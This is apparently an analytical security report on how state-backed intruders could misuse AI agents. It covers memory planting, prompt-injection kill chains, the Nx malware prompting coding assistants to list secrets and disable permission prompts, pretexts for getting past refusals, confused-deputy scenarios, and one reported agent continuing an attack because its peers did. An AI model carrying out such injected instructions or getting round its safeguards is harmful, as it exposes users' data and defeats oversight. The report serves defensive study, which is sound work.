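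Intruders can also relay commands through an AI company's servers. In July 2025, Microsoft's incident responders investigated an organisation where intruders had been present for several months, and found a backdoor they named SesameOp. The malware collected encrypted commands through an OpenAI service for developers and posted encrypted results back to it (Microsoft, 2025). A defender watching the network could mistake this traffic for a program using AI for ordinary work.

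The intruders used the service to pass messages, without involving a language model, and a file-sharing site might have worked almost as well. OpenAI's review found that the account had made only limited requests and had not otherwise used its models or services. OpenAI disabled the account and its access key. Microsoft concluded that the intruders wanted long-term access for espionage. That would fit a state group, but Microsoft did not name one.

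Google Threat Intelligence Group found in June 2025 that malware used in Ukraine by the Russian state group APT28 prompted a hosted model to write commands for finding and copying documents, then ran whatever the model returned. An operator or programmer would normally have written those commands. The malware probably used stolen tokens to access the model.

Both operations brought their own malware and did not need the victim to have an agent. In October 2024, a researcher's demonstration known as ZombAI used the victim's own assistant to receive the attacker's commands. Instructions planted in ChatGPT's memory made it check a public website for new commands during later conversations. Brodt and colleagues note that this requires both persistence and an agent that fetches untrusted material from the internet. If either is missing, the attacker is limited to what the original instructions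 asked for. No state group is publicly known to have controlled an agent this way.

### Why an ordinary back door may be better

Planted memory has serious weaknesses. A user can open ChatGPT's saved memories and delete a suspicious one, and a new model may not follow a note that the old model followed. A vendor can also block an attack route for all its customers at once. Planted memory also depends on how a model interprets text and on when the user next starts a conversation, whereas an ordinary back door runs exactly the command its operator sends.

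Attackers' choices support this argument. On 30 October, Hall (2026) reported in *Official Claude Code Extension Compromise* that someone had tampered with the official Claude Code extension on Cursor's marketplace. The attacker controlled software that developers install to run an AI agent, but used it to install an ordinary back door based on SSH, a standard way of logging in to computers remotely. The back door was designed for Mac, Linux and Windows, though it had bugs on some of them. Cursor removed the release. MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE likewise used an agent's settings to fetch a conventional back door, and SesameOp's operators used an AI service to communicate with one.

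This evidence is somewhat biased because defenders mostly find what their tools search for. Security software looks for malicious programs and suspicious connections, but few organisations routinely inspect their agents' stored memories. Incident reports would therefore contain more back doors than planted memories even if attackers used both equally often.

An intruder cannot always install a back door. Someone who can get text into a hosted assistant may be unable to run code on the vendor's servers or the user's laptop. Text planted in the assistant's memory also remains after the employer replaces that laptop, because the memory belongs to the user's account. A state group will probably prefer an ordinary back door wherever it can run code, perhaps with a token or an altered setting in reserve. Planted memory makes most sense when the group can reach no part of the target except the agent,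 or when a few leaked conversations would be worth the effort.

### What incident responders need to record

Responders should copy the agent's memory before wiping it, because wiping it would destroy evidence along with the attacker's influence. They also need to know when the agent saved each entry, in which conversation, and what it had just read. For documents the agent searches, they need a record of who added or changed each one and which passages the agent retrieved for each answer. Without that record, they may find a malicious document and still not know whether the agent used it. The vendor of a hosted assistant may hold most of these records, so the customer should arrange access before an incident.

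Agents' settings belong in the same records as code. Tenable recommends requiring review of every change to them and checking the files against a cryptographic fingerprint of the approved version. Companies should also log which version of each extension was installed and when. The warning about the Claude Code extension concerned a single release, and a company without version records would have had to search every developer's computer to find that release. ComplexDiscovery notes that most plans for preserving evidence leave out developers' workstations, build logs and agents' configuration files.

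For each token, responders need to know who requested it, which agent uses it, what it can reach, and when and from where it was last used. The MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE case is a good reason not to trust the label. Network logs should identify the program behind each connection to an AI service, and Microsoft published a search that does this for OpenAI's service. A connection from a developer's coding tool is normal, but one from an old system utility is worth investigating.

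How long a company keeps its logs also matters. If it deletes them after 90 days and an intruder has been present for 393, nobody will be able to reconstruct how the intruder got in or what the agent read at the time.

Cleaning up in the wrong order can cause further damage. VentureBeat reports that in the May worm, revoking stolen tokens could trigger a program that wiped the user's home folder if the machine was still running normally. Microsoft found a similar trap in the variant it analysed. Responders should therefore isolate the affected computer and preserve the evidence, then disable anything the malware left running, and only then revoke and replace the credentials from a clean machine.

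## How could an intruder work through an agent's own permissions?

An intruder who acts only through the victim's own agent may need no back door and leave no malware. State groups such as Volt Typhoon already work this way with administrators' tools, and intruders using agents would be hard to catch for the same reasons.

### Why legitimate tools hide an intruder

CISA's *Joint Guidance Identifying and Mitigating LOTL* (2024), written with other American and allied agencies, explains why living off the land works so well for Chinese and Russian state groups. Administrators use the same tools every day, and the tools carry valid digital signatures, so makers of security software may assume the tools are safe. Administrators also sometimes ask for exceptions so that the software won't block their work. Default logs often lack the detail to distinguish an administrator's commands from an intruder's.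 CISA's own testers, who break into federal networks to check their defences, frequently use publicly known techniques of this kind, and defenders rarely notice.

Automated accounts, such as those used by vulnerability scanners and management programs, often take highly privileged actions that look suspicious. CISA warns that these can "drown analysts in log events" if nobody has categorised them.

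CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* found that 82 percent of the security company's detections in 2025 involved no malware. That figure excludes undetected intrusions and probably includes many in which the intruder logged in with a stolen password.

An AI agent is like an automated account whose work changes with each request, so a change in its behaviour is harder to spot than in a backup program that copies the same servers at the same hour each night. A purchasing agent might write to forty suppliers in the morning and open an unfamiliar contract in the afternoon because someone asked about it. Employees also do varied work, but they stop at the end of the day. Volt Typhoon may have kept to office hours, but an intruder working through an agent that runs all night would not have to.

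As a hypothetical example, suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions in a day and ten of them serve an intruder. A detector that catches 90 percent of the bad actions and wrongly flags 1 percent of the good ones would raise about 109 alerts, nine of them real. If the agent's work is so varied that the detector wrongly flags 5 percent of the good actions, it would raise about 509 alerts, with still only nine real.

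### The procurement scenario

Guidance from six agencies, led by the Australian Signals Directorate, describes a hypothetical scenario in which an intruder misuses a purchasing agent.

The company wants the purchasing agent to work without interruption, so it gives it broad access to financial systems, email and stored contracts. The company reviews those permissions only once, when it deploys the agent. Over time, other agents come to rely on the purchasing agent's output without checking it.

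An intruder then compromises a low-risk tool that the agent uses. The agencies don't say what the tool is, but it could be a currency converter, which a company is unlikely to guard closely. Through the tool, the intruder can use the agent's excessive permissions to change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert. The audit log records each action under the agent's trusted identity, so the entries look legitimate and the company takes longer to realise that anything is wrong.

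The scenario gives little detail on how a compromised converter could lead to an approved payment. The agencies note elsewhere in the guidance that tools can send almost any instruction back to the model, so the converter's answer could carry an indirect prompt injection. The intruder might also find the agent's access token through the converter and use it to contact the payment system directly.

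An intruder who gives the agent instructions makes it a confused deputy, while one who steals its token impersonates it without the agent doing anything. The audit log could look much the same either way. But requests made with a stolen token may come from an unfamiliar computer, which a security team can watch for. A confused deputy's requests come from the usual computer and software.

Ordinary access controls do little against a confused deputy. The payment system checks only whether the agent is allowed to approve payments, so the check passes even if an intruder caused the agent to approve one.

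In another of the agencies' scenarios, an employee outside the IT group asks an agent that installs software updates to install one and also delete the firewall's logs. The employee doesn't have permission to delete the logs, but the company has let the agent change files almost anywhere, so the agent does both without any tool being compromised. The employee in the scenario is a malicious insider, but a state group that had taken over an innocent employee's account could make the same request, and the deleted logs might have shown how the group got in.

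### Trust between agents

An intruder could also exploit trust between agents. If a second agent pays whatever the purchasing agent approves, the intruder can get money out without touching the second agent or its tools. Intruders have long exploited trust between people in the same way, sending phishing emails from a colleague's hacked account because people are less suspicious of messages from inside their organization.

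The agencies' guidance describes a hypothetical case of lateral movement between agents. A company adds an outside scheduling component to a customer support agent and grants the component broad access at start-up. The system relies on that initial grant instead of checking permission for each request, so an intruder who compromises the component can use sensitive account functions and then reach the neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

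Agents often can't reliably judge messages from other agents. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, current agent software has no standard model for deciding how far agents should trust each other. One agent with a malicious skill can therefore influence agents that never installed the skill, including coordinating agents with access to a company's live systems. *When Child Inherits* (2026) describes another route, in which a compromised agent puts hostile instructions in the prompts it writes for new agents it creates.

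Researchers have proposed labelling each message with its source, so that the receiving agent can tell an instruction from text that another agent is passing on. This works less well if the sending agent rewrites the text. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) warns that an agent may rephrase a malicious instruction as a legitimate task for another agent, and that the software coordinating them often loses track of where an instruction came from. The label would then correctly name the purchasing agent as the sender but would not show where the instruction originated.

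The problem is worse when the agents belong to different organisations. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that a compromise can begin in another company's agent and spread to an organisation that could not see or control it there. A state group that wanted a ministry's documents might start by compromising a small supplier's agent that exchanges messages with the ministry's agent.

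Most of the evidence for this kind of spread comes from experiments. Gupta's *AI Agents Can Infect Each Other* describes an August 2026 preprint by researchers at Anthropic and EPFL, a Swiss university. The researchers found that self-copying instructions could pass from agent to agent through the files agents use as memory. Agents can also influence each other without an outside intruder. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* recounts how an OpenAI agent attacking the AI company Hugging Face reasoned that it should carry on because its peers were doing so.

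One real attack in 2026 came fairly close. In February, a researcher disclosed that planted text could compromise the automated system that built and published an AI coding assistant. Eight days later, according to Schneider's *AI agents as attack pivots*, someone used the flaw to obtain the token for publishing the assistant's package and released a tampered update. Developers who installed it during the next eight hours or so received an unwanted program. The attacker got from a public comment field to a trusted software package through an agent with access to both, without directly touching any of the developers' machines.

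That case matters more than a laboratory demonstration because an outsider used text to gain access. But the attacker moved from an agent to a publishing system, and nobody has publicly attributed the attack to a state group. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no confirmed public case of an outside intruder moving from one agent to another inside a real victim's systems.

### The Nx malware and its victims' AI tools

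In May, Google warned that intruders already inside a network could use the organisation's own AI models. A spy in that position may have access to far more documents than anyone could read, and copying all of them could attract attention. An assistant that searches the whole collection might find the few dozen worth taking. Google Threat Intelligence Group adds that the danger depends heavily on the organisation and on which component the intruder has compromised.

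An attacker had tried a crude version of this nine months earlier, in August 2025, after stealing a token for publishing Nx on npm. Nx helps developers build and test software, and they download it millions of times a week. Malicious versions appeared late on 26 August and stayed available for just over five hours, according to Kurmi (2025), who calls the attack the first documented case of malware using AI command-line tools for reconnaissance and theft.

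The malware was mostly conventional. It collected access tokens and other secrets from developers' computers and posted them in public repositories it created under the victims' GitHub accounts. But it also searched for Claude, Gemini and Amazon's Q, which developers can run by typing commands. If it found one of these tools, it tried to turn off the tool's usual requests for permission and prompted the tool to list files that might be valuable. Early versions targeted cryptocurrency wallets and keys, and later ones targeted a wider range of text and settings files. The malware then uploaded files from the list.

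The malware could already run programs as the developer, so it prompted the AI tool directly, as the developer might have, and did not need to hide an instruction in a document that an agent might never read. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* cites a researcher, McCarty, who sees the method as an evolution of living off the land, because the attacker used trusted tools that were already installed.

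The tools did not reliably carry out the intruder's requests. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* found at least one of the tools on about half of the victims' computers. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests. Q, which uses Claude models, also refused some, and Gemini refused less often. One version of the request claimed to be part of an authorised security test, which Wiz found led to refusals. The Chinese group that used Claude Code for espionage the following month had more success with a similar claim.

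Other attempts failed for more ordinary reasons. Almost a quarter of the Gemini searches hit the tool's default limit on which folders it could read. Some accounts were out of credit or had faulty settings. Many searches covered only Nx's own folder and found 14 or 15 harmless files. The AI part of the theft worked in under a quarter of cases.

GitGuardian's *The Nx s1ngularity Attack* (2025) gives slightly different counts. The company found an AI tool on 33 percent of the compromised systems. Of the 366 systems where the malware targeted such a tool, 95 (26 percent) produced the requested list. GitGuardian thinks many tools refused, but Wiz's findings suggest that refusals explain only part of the other 74 percent.

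Even when the tools followed the attacker's instructions, the attacker gained little from them. Wiz found fewer than 100 different working secrets in about 20,000 files, whereas the attack as a whole leaked more than 2,000. Stolen GitHub tokens did far more damage. Within two days, someone used them to make more than 6,700 private repositories public.

The Nx case is therefore good evidence that attackers will use a victim's AI tools, but weak evidence that those tools help them much. It may understate what a state group could do, because the malware ran unattended and sent the same request to many computers. A person working inside one network could react to a refusal, or ask for something so ordinary that no model would refuse it. But an intruder who can use Windows' own administration tools may see no reason to use an AI tool, which, unlike them, might refuse a request that looks like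 theft.

CrowdStrike (2026) reports that attackers exploited legitimate AI tools at more than 90 organisations, using malicious prompts to generate commands for stealing credentials and cryptocurrency. This sounds much like the Nx attack, and some victims may be in both counts, so adding the two together could overstate the total.

### Can defenders tell an agent from an intruder?

Few of the Nx victims noticed the theft themselves. Wiz contacted more than 50 large organisations, and the vast majority said they hadn't known about it. Much of the evidence was in developers' own GitHub accounts, which their employers' logs didn't cover. Almost 90 percent of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked more than a day after GitHub had removed the repositories containing the stolen secrets.

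Agents could make such gaps larger, because many organisations cannot tell which actions are an agent's. In Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), 68 percent of organisations surveyed said they couldn't clearly distinguish agents' activity from people's. Aembit, which sells access controls for software and agents, commissioned the survey, so it had an interest in finding a problem. But the answers about accounts make the figure believable. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* reports that 43 percent of organisations let agents use a shared or generic service account, and 31 percent let them act under a human user's identity. Only 36 percent gave an agent its own dedicated identity. (Many organisations used more than one method.)

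If an agent acts under an employee's name, an investigator may first have to work out whether the employee, the agent or an intruder opened a file. If several agents were involved, the investigator may also have to trace the instructions passed between them, using logs that the agencies describe as fragmented, repetitive and very large. The same prompt can lead to different actions, so repeating the task may not reproduce what happened.

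Research also suggests that an intruder may be hard to trace through agents' records. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test in which researchers ran existing records of agents' work through a monitoring program. The records rarely included approvals and never included timestamps. Without timestamps, an investigator can't establish whether an agent changed its behaviour before or after it read a suspicious email. The same paper cites a benchmark of failures in teams of agents, on which the best of three early methods identified the step responsible in only 14.2 percent of cases. Those were ordinary failures, and an intruder trying to look normal would presumably be harder to find.

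Companies could keep much better records of what agents do. An employer can log that an employee opened a contract, but not why. With an agent, the surrounding software can save the request, everything the agent read, every tool it used and the result. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends also recording the agent's permissions at the time, any approval, and the chain of people and agents the request passed through. In the procurement scenario, such a record would show that the agent approved a payment just after a currency converter returned a paragraph of instructions.

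Keeping these records need not slow the agent much. In a test reported in *Auditable Agents* (2026), checking each action before it ran and writing a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. Each record can, for instance, include a cryptographic fingerprint of the previous one, so that later deletions or changes can be detected. The paper also found that investigators could partly work out who was responsible for an action even when conventional logs were missing.

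Companies can also restrict agents in ways that staff would not tolerate. They can approve each of an agent's payments individually, limit it to a short list of tools, and stop it partway through a task. The Cloud Security Alliance found in another survey that 53 percent of organisations let agents act alone on low-risk tasks but have people review riskier ones.

This advantage has limits. An intruder who steals an agent's token can bypass the software that does the logging, so the receiving service has to keep its own records. Full records would also be worth stealing, because they gather prompts, documents and personal data in one place. A company also can't log an agent it doesn't know about, and in the same survey, 82 percent of enterprises had agents in their systems that they had not known about.

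For now, the evidence suggests that agents make detection harder in most organisations, because poor records and shared accounts are common and the better methods are mostly proposals or prototypes. *Auditable Agents* found 617 security problems in six prominent open-source projects and concluded that many projects lack even the basics needed for an audit. The paper's figure of 8.3 milliseconds measures the delay that keeping good records would add, not how many intruders those records would catch.

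The most useful test would have the same team carry out the same intrusion twice, once through an employee's account and once through an agent, and compare how long defenders take to notice. Nobody seems to have published such a test. An intruder using an agent might not need to be very stealthy to go unnoticed, since defenders rarely noticed CISA's testers even when no agent was involved.

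## Which techniques does prompt injection make easier?

Prompt injection helps an intruder most with initial access and data theft, and in several published cases a single message achieved both. It helps somewhat with persistence and lateral movement, but very little with command and control. Almost all of the evidence comes from researchers' demonstrations, which show that an attack is possible but not how often anyone attempts it.

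### Seven stages and 36 cases

Security teams often describe an intrusion as a "kill chain", a series of steps that defenders can try to interrupt. The arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin published a well-known version in 2011. *The Promptware Kill Chain*, by Brodt and colleagues, adapts the idea to attacks that work through a prompt, and sorts 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026 into seven stages.

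In this scheme, initial access is complete once the hostile text is in the model's input. Privilege escalation means jailbreaking the model so that it does something it would otherwise refuse. In reconnaissance, the text gets the model to work out which files, tools and accounts it can reach. Persistence keeps the instructions available for later sessions, and command and control lets the attacker change them from outside. Lateral movement spreads the attack to other agents, applications or users. The last stage, actions on objective, is the attacker's original goal, such as stolen data or a payment.

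Attackers can skip or merge stages, although command and control depends on persistence. *Invitation Is All You Need*, a 2025 demonstration against Google Assistant, went through five stages. The researchers put instructions in the title of a calendar invitation. When the user asked about upcoming meetings, the assistant opened Zoom and streamed video of the user. Brodt and colleagues explain in *Lawfare* that the attack did not include reconnaissance or command and control.

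The paper has conflicting totals for the cases that reach four or more stages. The revised version of 10 February 2026 has "at least twenty-one" in its abstract and "at least fifteen" in its introduction, while its tables support 22. Seven of the 22 date from 2024 and 15 from 2025 or January 2026, so the introduction seems to count only the later group. No case has more than five stages.

Even 22 is a generous count. The tables list 17 cases with persistence, but in nine of these the "persistent" element was just a message or document that the assistant might retrieve again, such as the EchoLeak email that stayed in the mailbox. If those nine didn't count as persistence, the number of cases reaching four stages would fall from 22 to 17. The number of stages is also a poor guide to danger, because a spy might need only a few. In one three-stage case, a poisoned skill file got Claude Cowork,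 an agent for office work, to send out a user's files.

Brodt and colleagues describe their cases as prominent and documented, but they don't explain how they searched for them or what they left out. They find that attacks have become more elaborate. None of the three cases from 2023 reached four stages, compared with 58 percent of those from 2024 and 71 percent of later ones. But this may only show that researchers needed more impressive attacks to present at conferences once the simple ones had been published. *The Devil is in the Context*, a November 2026 paper that classifies prompt injections, is more explicit about its selection. It examines six public cases chosen because they differ from each other, and it does not present them as a survey.

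Nearly all of the 36 cases are demonstrations. The main exception is Freysa, an AI agent that controlled a cryptocurrency wallet. In November 2024, someone persuaded it to transfer about $47,000, but Freysa was a public game in which people paid to attempt this, so the money was not stolen from an unsuspecting victim. Outside the 36 cases, the paper cites the theft of about $100,000 from aixbt, a cryptocurrency bot, as an example of what a prompt can do. However, the headline of one of the paper's sources attributes that loss to unauthorised access to a dashboard, which sounds more like an ordinary break-in than prompt injection.

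### The comparison with ordinary methods

The table shows what intruders have usually needed and what the documented injections made unnecessary. The counts come from the case table in *The Promptware Kill Chain*. "Strong" means only that researchers have repeatedly shown on real products that the technique can work.

| Technique | What an intruder needed before | What injection removed from that need | Strength of the evidence |
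|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Someone who opens, clicks or runs something, a stolen password, or a flaw in exposed equipment | The person's mistake, and sometimes any action beyond normal use of the agent | Strong. All 36 cases, plus a real attack on a coding assistant's publishing system in February 2026 |
| Privilege escalation | A software flaw or an administrator's credentials | Very little, because the agent usually had the necessary permissions already | Weak. 33 cases, but the term has a different meaning here |
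| Reconnaissance | Time to explore the network | Some of the exploring, if the model can find out what it has access to | Very weak. One case |
| Persistence | A program that runs at start-up, or a spare account | The need to run code on the victim's computer | Moderate. 17 demonstrations, nine of them relying on stored messages or documents |
| Lateral movement | Credentials for the next system, or a flaw in it | The credentials, where agents or applications were already connected | Moderate to weak. 11 demonstrations |
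| Command and control | Malware, and a server that attracts no attention | The malware | Weak. Two demonstrations |
| Data theft | A way to find the files, copy them and get them out unnoticed | Most of the work, if the agent could search the data and had a way to send it out | Strong. 20 demonstrations |

No state group is publicly known to have used prompt injection for any of these seven purposes. UAC-0099, the Russia-aligned group that planted text in its malware, was trying to avoid analysis, which is not a separate stage in the study.

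Prompt injection can make data theft easier because an agent may already have a search tool and an account that can open the right documents. In an ordinary intrusion, the intruder has to find the documents and such an account first, so the theft can come months after initial access. In August 2024, researchers showed that a message in a public Slack channel could make Slack's AI assistant leak information from private channels. In the ForcedLeak demonstration, hostile text submitted through an ordinary web form got Salesforce's agent to send customer records to a domain the researchers had bought for $5. The domain's previous registration had lapsed, but Salesforce's software still trusted it.

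This is a considerable advantage for a spy who wants documents. It is less useful to an intruder who wants a lasting presence in a network, because text in a model's input isn't the same as a program on a computer. Researchers managed to run their own code in only five of the 36 cases. Brodt and colleagues point out that running code could then be the first step of a conventional state intrusion, which would no longer need the agent.

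Privilege escalation needs the most caution, because ATT&CK and the study define it differently. ATT&CK uses the term for gaining more powerful permissions, such as an administrator's, while the study uses it for jailbreaking a model into using permissions it already has. Some entries in the study's table fit even that definition poorly. For EchoLeak, the table lists Copilot's automatic mixing of retrieved material into its input, which is a design weakness rather than a jailbreak. An agent with an administrator's permissions can do as much damage as an administrator, but the company granted those permissions before the attack.

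In the one case with reconnaissance, from August 2024, researchers built a prompt that made an application's own model identify what was worth attacking. Most of the other attacks didn't need this, because the researchers already knew which product they were targeting and had planned each step in advance. *ChainWatch* (2026), a paper on detecting attacks against agents, uses a six-stage model with reconnaissance before the injection, followed by a period in which the attacker behaves innocently to build trust. That order is closer to how state groups are known to work. Volt Typhoon studied its victims' networks and staff at length, and an injection written for one ministry's agent would probably need similar preparation.

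In four of the 11 lateral movement cases, the agent only used permissions it already had. When Google Assistant opened Zoom, for example, the attack moved from one application to another on the same device. That is bad for the user, but defenders usually mean much more than this by lateral movement. The demonstrations of text that copies itself are more worrying. In March 2024, researchers showed that an email assistant could include hostile instructions in the messages it drafted, and that these instructions reached other people's assistants if the user sent the messages.

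Prompt injection helps least with command and control. Apart from ZombAI, only Reprompt, a January 2026 demonstration against Microsoft Copilot, let the attacker keep changing the instructions, and that control lasted only for the session. In two other cases, researchers used an injection to install ordinary malware and then sent commands through the malware. Once attackers can run a program, they evidently have little reason to keep sending instructions through a language model.

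### What does not get easier

An injection can't reach a system that no agent can access. Volt Typhoon entered through firewalls and was interested in physical equipment. Hostile text read by a water company's email agent would not affect the company's pumps unless the agent was connected to them, directly or through other systems. In general, an agent's permissions limit what an injection can do. Brodt and colleagues consider an application less risky, even if it is vulnerable to injection, when it has no persistence, links to other systems or powerful tools.

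Injection also can't supply an approval that a person has to give somewhere else, such as a second employee confirming a large payment on a separate device. But the software has to wait for the approval, and some products did not. In a January 2026 demonstration against Notion, a popular note-taking program, the AI saved its edits before the user had approved them, and information about staff leaked before the user could refuse. A person can also approve the wrong thing. The security company Trail of Bits showed in August 2025 that a planted bug report could make GitHub Copilot add a back door to a project, disguised well enough to pass human review.

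Prompt injection also does not replace the skills that make state groups dangerous once they are inside. It does not identify the employee worth targeting, as TraderTraitor did at Ginco, or move stolen cryptocurrency before anyone can freeze it. Brodt and colleagues compare the sequence of steps in an injection attack to malware campaigns such as Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, and NotPetya, which paralysed companies around the world in 2017. Both kinds of attack proceed in several steps, but none of the 36 cases came close to the damage that Stuxnet or NotPetya caused.

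### Reasons for a state group to avoid injection

A state group planning an operation wants a method it can rely on. Malware usually does the same thing each time it runs on the same system, but a model can follow a planted instruction in one conversation and ignore it in the next. Weaknesses also vary a good deal between models. Damianakis and Psounis report that these weaknesses depend more on a model's family and training than on how capable it is, so an attack's success against one product is weak evidence that it will work against another. In two public contests, only about 2 percent of the distinct texts submitted succeeded.

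Anyone who finds planted text can read it. ESET published the comment that UAC-0099 had put in its malware and named the technique GuardBreaker, so anyone who builds an AI scanner can now test against it. A single customer exposed the questions that Alibaba Cloud was sending to agents. Text on public websites is even easier to collect. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari and Acharya (2026) checked 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed about 15,300 injections on 11,700 pages, roughly one page in 100,000. Most came from a small number of templates. About 70 percent of the injections were in parts of the page that a browser does not display, but researchers can still detect them with a scanner.

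This objection is weaker for a message written for one official, because no public scan will find it. But a copy may stay in the mailbox, and it could show an investigator what the group wanted much more clearly than a stolen password would.

A model update can also ruin months of an attacker's preparation without the vendor knowing. Claude Opus 5, for example, resisted injection better than Opus 4.8 in the Gray Swan test that The Decoder reported. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Opus 5 in July. An intrusion that relied on fooling a model and lasted as long as the BRICKSTORM ones would probably have to keep working through several model releases.

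State attackers may not need prompt injection, since ordinary phishing still works. *State-linked actor targets US AI policy experts in credential phishing campaigns* (Jones, 2026) describes a China-linked espionage operation that sought insight into American AI strategy and regulation. The targets work on AI, and some of them presumably use agents, but the attackers went after their passwords. A password lets a spy search the whole mailbox at leisure and in a predictable way.

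Google gives a similar explanation for the lack of serious attacks on the web. Attackers consider whether an attack is worth the effort, and until recently injection was difficult and a hijacked AI system often couldn't carry out the attacker's instructions reliably. Google expects that to change because agents are becoming more capable and attackers can use their own agents to reduce the work. Google sells protection, but its reasoning is sound, since the improvements that make an agent more useful to its owner also make it more useful to an intruder.

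### The reply: a patient attacker needs only one success

Most of these objections assume that the target would see the attacker's failed attempts. A state group could buy the same product as its target, set up a test account and make most of its mistakes there, out of the target's sight. It wouldn't need the vendor's secrets either. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, reviewed 37 papers on attacks and found that 28 required no access to the model's inner workings.

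Published success rates may also make agents look safer than they would be against such a group. Wang and colleagues found that developers of defences mostly test them with hand-written attacks, although 14 of the 37 papers they examined used automated search to find better ones. According to Damianakis and Psounis, participants in a public contest favoured methods that standard benchmarks underrepresent. OpenAI has begun to respond by training a model, GPT-Red, to attack its other models. TechRepublic reports that GPT-Red got malicious instructions past the three GPT-5.6 models in about 3 to 4 percent of indirect attempts. These rates come from OpenAI's test environments and do not measure the probability of a real breach.

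Private testing has limits too. A test account doesn't contain the target's documents, settings or habits, and the target may use a different model or extra filters. A vendor may also notice someone repeatedly testing attacks on its service, but not if the group tests a downloadable model on its own computers. Private testing therefore only partly resolves the objection about unreliable results. It doesn't affect the objection about phishing, because a group that can get the password doesn't need to study the agent.

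How much does the need for only one success help the attacker? Gray Swan's test of Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, gives results for three numbers of attempts. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single strong attack succeeded 4.7 percent of the time. If every attempt had an independent 4.7 percent chance, the probability of at least one success in ten would be

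$$1-(1-0.047)^{10} \approx 0.38,$$

and in 100 attempts it would be about 99 percent. A rate that looks tolerable for one email would thus become near-certain failure for an agent that reads a hundred hostile ones.

The measured rates were 33.6 percent after ten attempts and 63 percent after 100. The first is close to the prediction, but the second is far below it. Both fit a simple model in which the attacks never work in 37 percent of the test cases and each attempt has a 7.5 percent chance of success in the other 63 percent. The average for one attempt is then 4.7 percent, as measured, and the expected rates are 34 percent after ten attempts and 63 percent after 100. After 100 attempts, the attacks have succeeded in nearly every case where they can, so another thousand of the same kind would add almost nothing. Gray Swan's cases surely don't divide so neatly, but the example shows why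 an attacker can't count on succeeding just by making more attempts.

Attempts against a real organisation are even less independent. They face the same model, filters and permissions, so whatever stopped the first message will probably stop the next fifty. If the security team notices one, it can block the rest. Attackers also learn from failure. Freysa transferred its money on the 482nd attempt, and the first 481 probably didn't all use the same approach.

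Willison (2026) discusses a public challenge in which about 6,000 attempts failed to get a secret out of an assistant running Claude Opus 4.6. Willison takes this as a sign that developers' training against injection is working, but still would not let such an agent do anything irreversible, because a later attempt with a better idea could still succeed. For a state group, the number of attempts probably matters less than whether its staff can find an approach nobody has tried. Public cases offer little help in judging whether they can, since those cases would not include an approach that worked and stayed secret.

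## Which deployments are most exposed to a state attacker?

The deployments most exposed to a state attacker are probably coding agents used by developers whose software many others install, and personal agents connected to the private accounts of officials and system administrators. The evidence is better for coding agents, because a suspected North Korean group has already altered a coding agent's settings to fetch a back door. For personal agents, the evidence is mostly what spies did with private email before agents existed.

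### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Two published tests help to identify dangerous agents, although neither is specific to states. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes three properties that together let an attacker steal data. The agent has access to private data, such as a mailbox; it is exposed to untrusted content, meaning text or images an attacker controls can reach the model; and it can communicate externally in a way that could send the data out. An attacker can't steal data this way if the agent has no private data or can't send it out.

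An assistant with no email tool may still meet the last condition, because loading an image from a website or showing the user a link to click can be enough. Willison lists more than fifteen products in which researchers had found the combination since April 2023. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. But a user who connects tools from several suppliers can recreate the combination in a way that no single vendor can fix.

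Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta and turns it into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

To "change state" means to alter something, such as by deleting a file or making a payment. The trifecta covers only data theft, so this addition extends it to sabotage and fraud. If an agent needs all three properties, a person or some other reliable check should approve its actions.

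Meta's main example is an email assistant, which can satisfy the rule in three ways. It can read messages only from trusted senders, which removes A. It can work in a test environment without real data, which removes B. Or it can send messages only to trusted recipients or only after the user has checked the draft, which limits C. An agent can also change configuration partway through a task. For example, it might browse the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

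In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) welcomed the rule but objected that Meta's diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe", because an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B covers any system that matters to the user's security, so an agent without B could change only things that don't matter. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

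With Ayzenberg's reply, the rule works only if the owner can tell what is sensitive, and what is sensitive depends partly on the attacker. A company may consider its staff directory and meeting calendar fairly harmless, but a state group could use them to choose which engineer to approach with a fake job offer.

### What the tests leave out

Both tests are about text that reaches a model, so they miss attacks that bypass the model. A tampered extension or an altered settings file can run code on a developer's computer even if the agent never reads a stranger's email. An agent could therefore satisfy the Rule of Two and still be exposed through its update channel. Meta warns that the rule does not replace least privilege or protect against every threat to agents.

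Memory is a problem because the rule applies "within a session". A new session normally starts without anything the agent read in the last one, but notes in long-term memory carry over. To apply the rule properly, a company would have to treat memory as untrusted input whenever the agent could have written to it after reading outside content. Many personal agents would then have property A almost all the time.

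The tests also cover only one agent at a time. The guidance led by the Australian Signals Directorate warns that attackers can steal agents' keys when organisations leave them unchanged for long periods, share them among several agents or protect them poorly. If a harmless scheduling agent shares a key with an agent that handles payments, an attacker who steals the key from either one gets the same access. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential gets an agent into a system but does not establish which actions someone has authorised. Assessing agents separately can also miss the risk when they trust each other's messages, because one can supply the untrusted text and another the private data.

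### Four common deployments

All four deployments below, in their usual form, meet all three conditions of both tests. The tests can therefore show that each deployment needs limits, but not which of them a state would choose.

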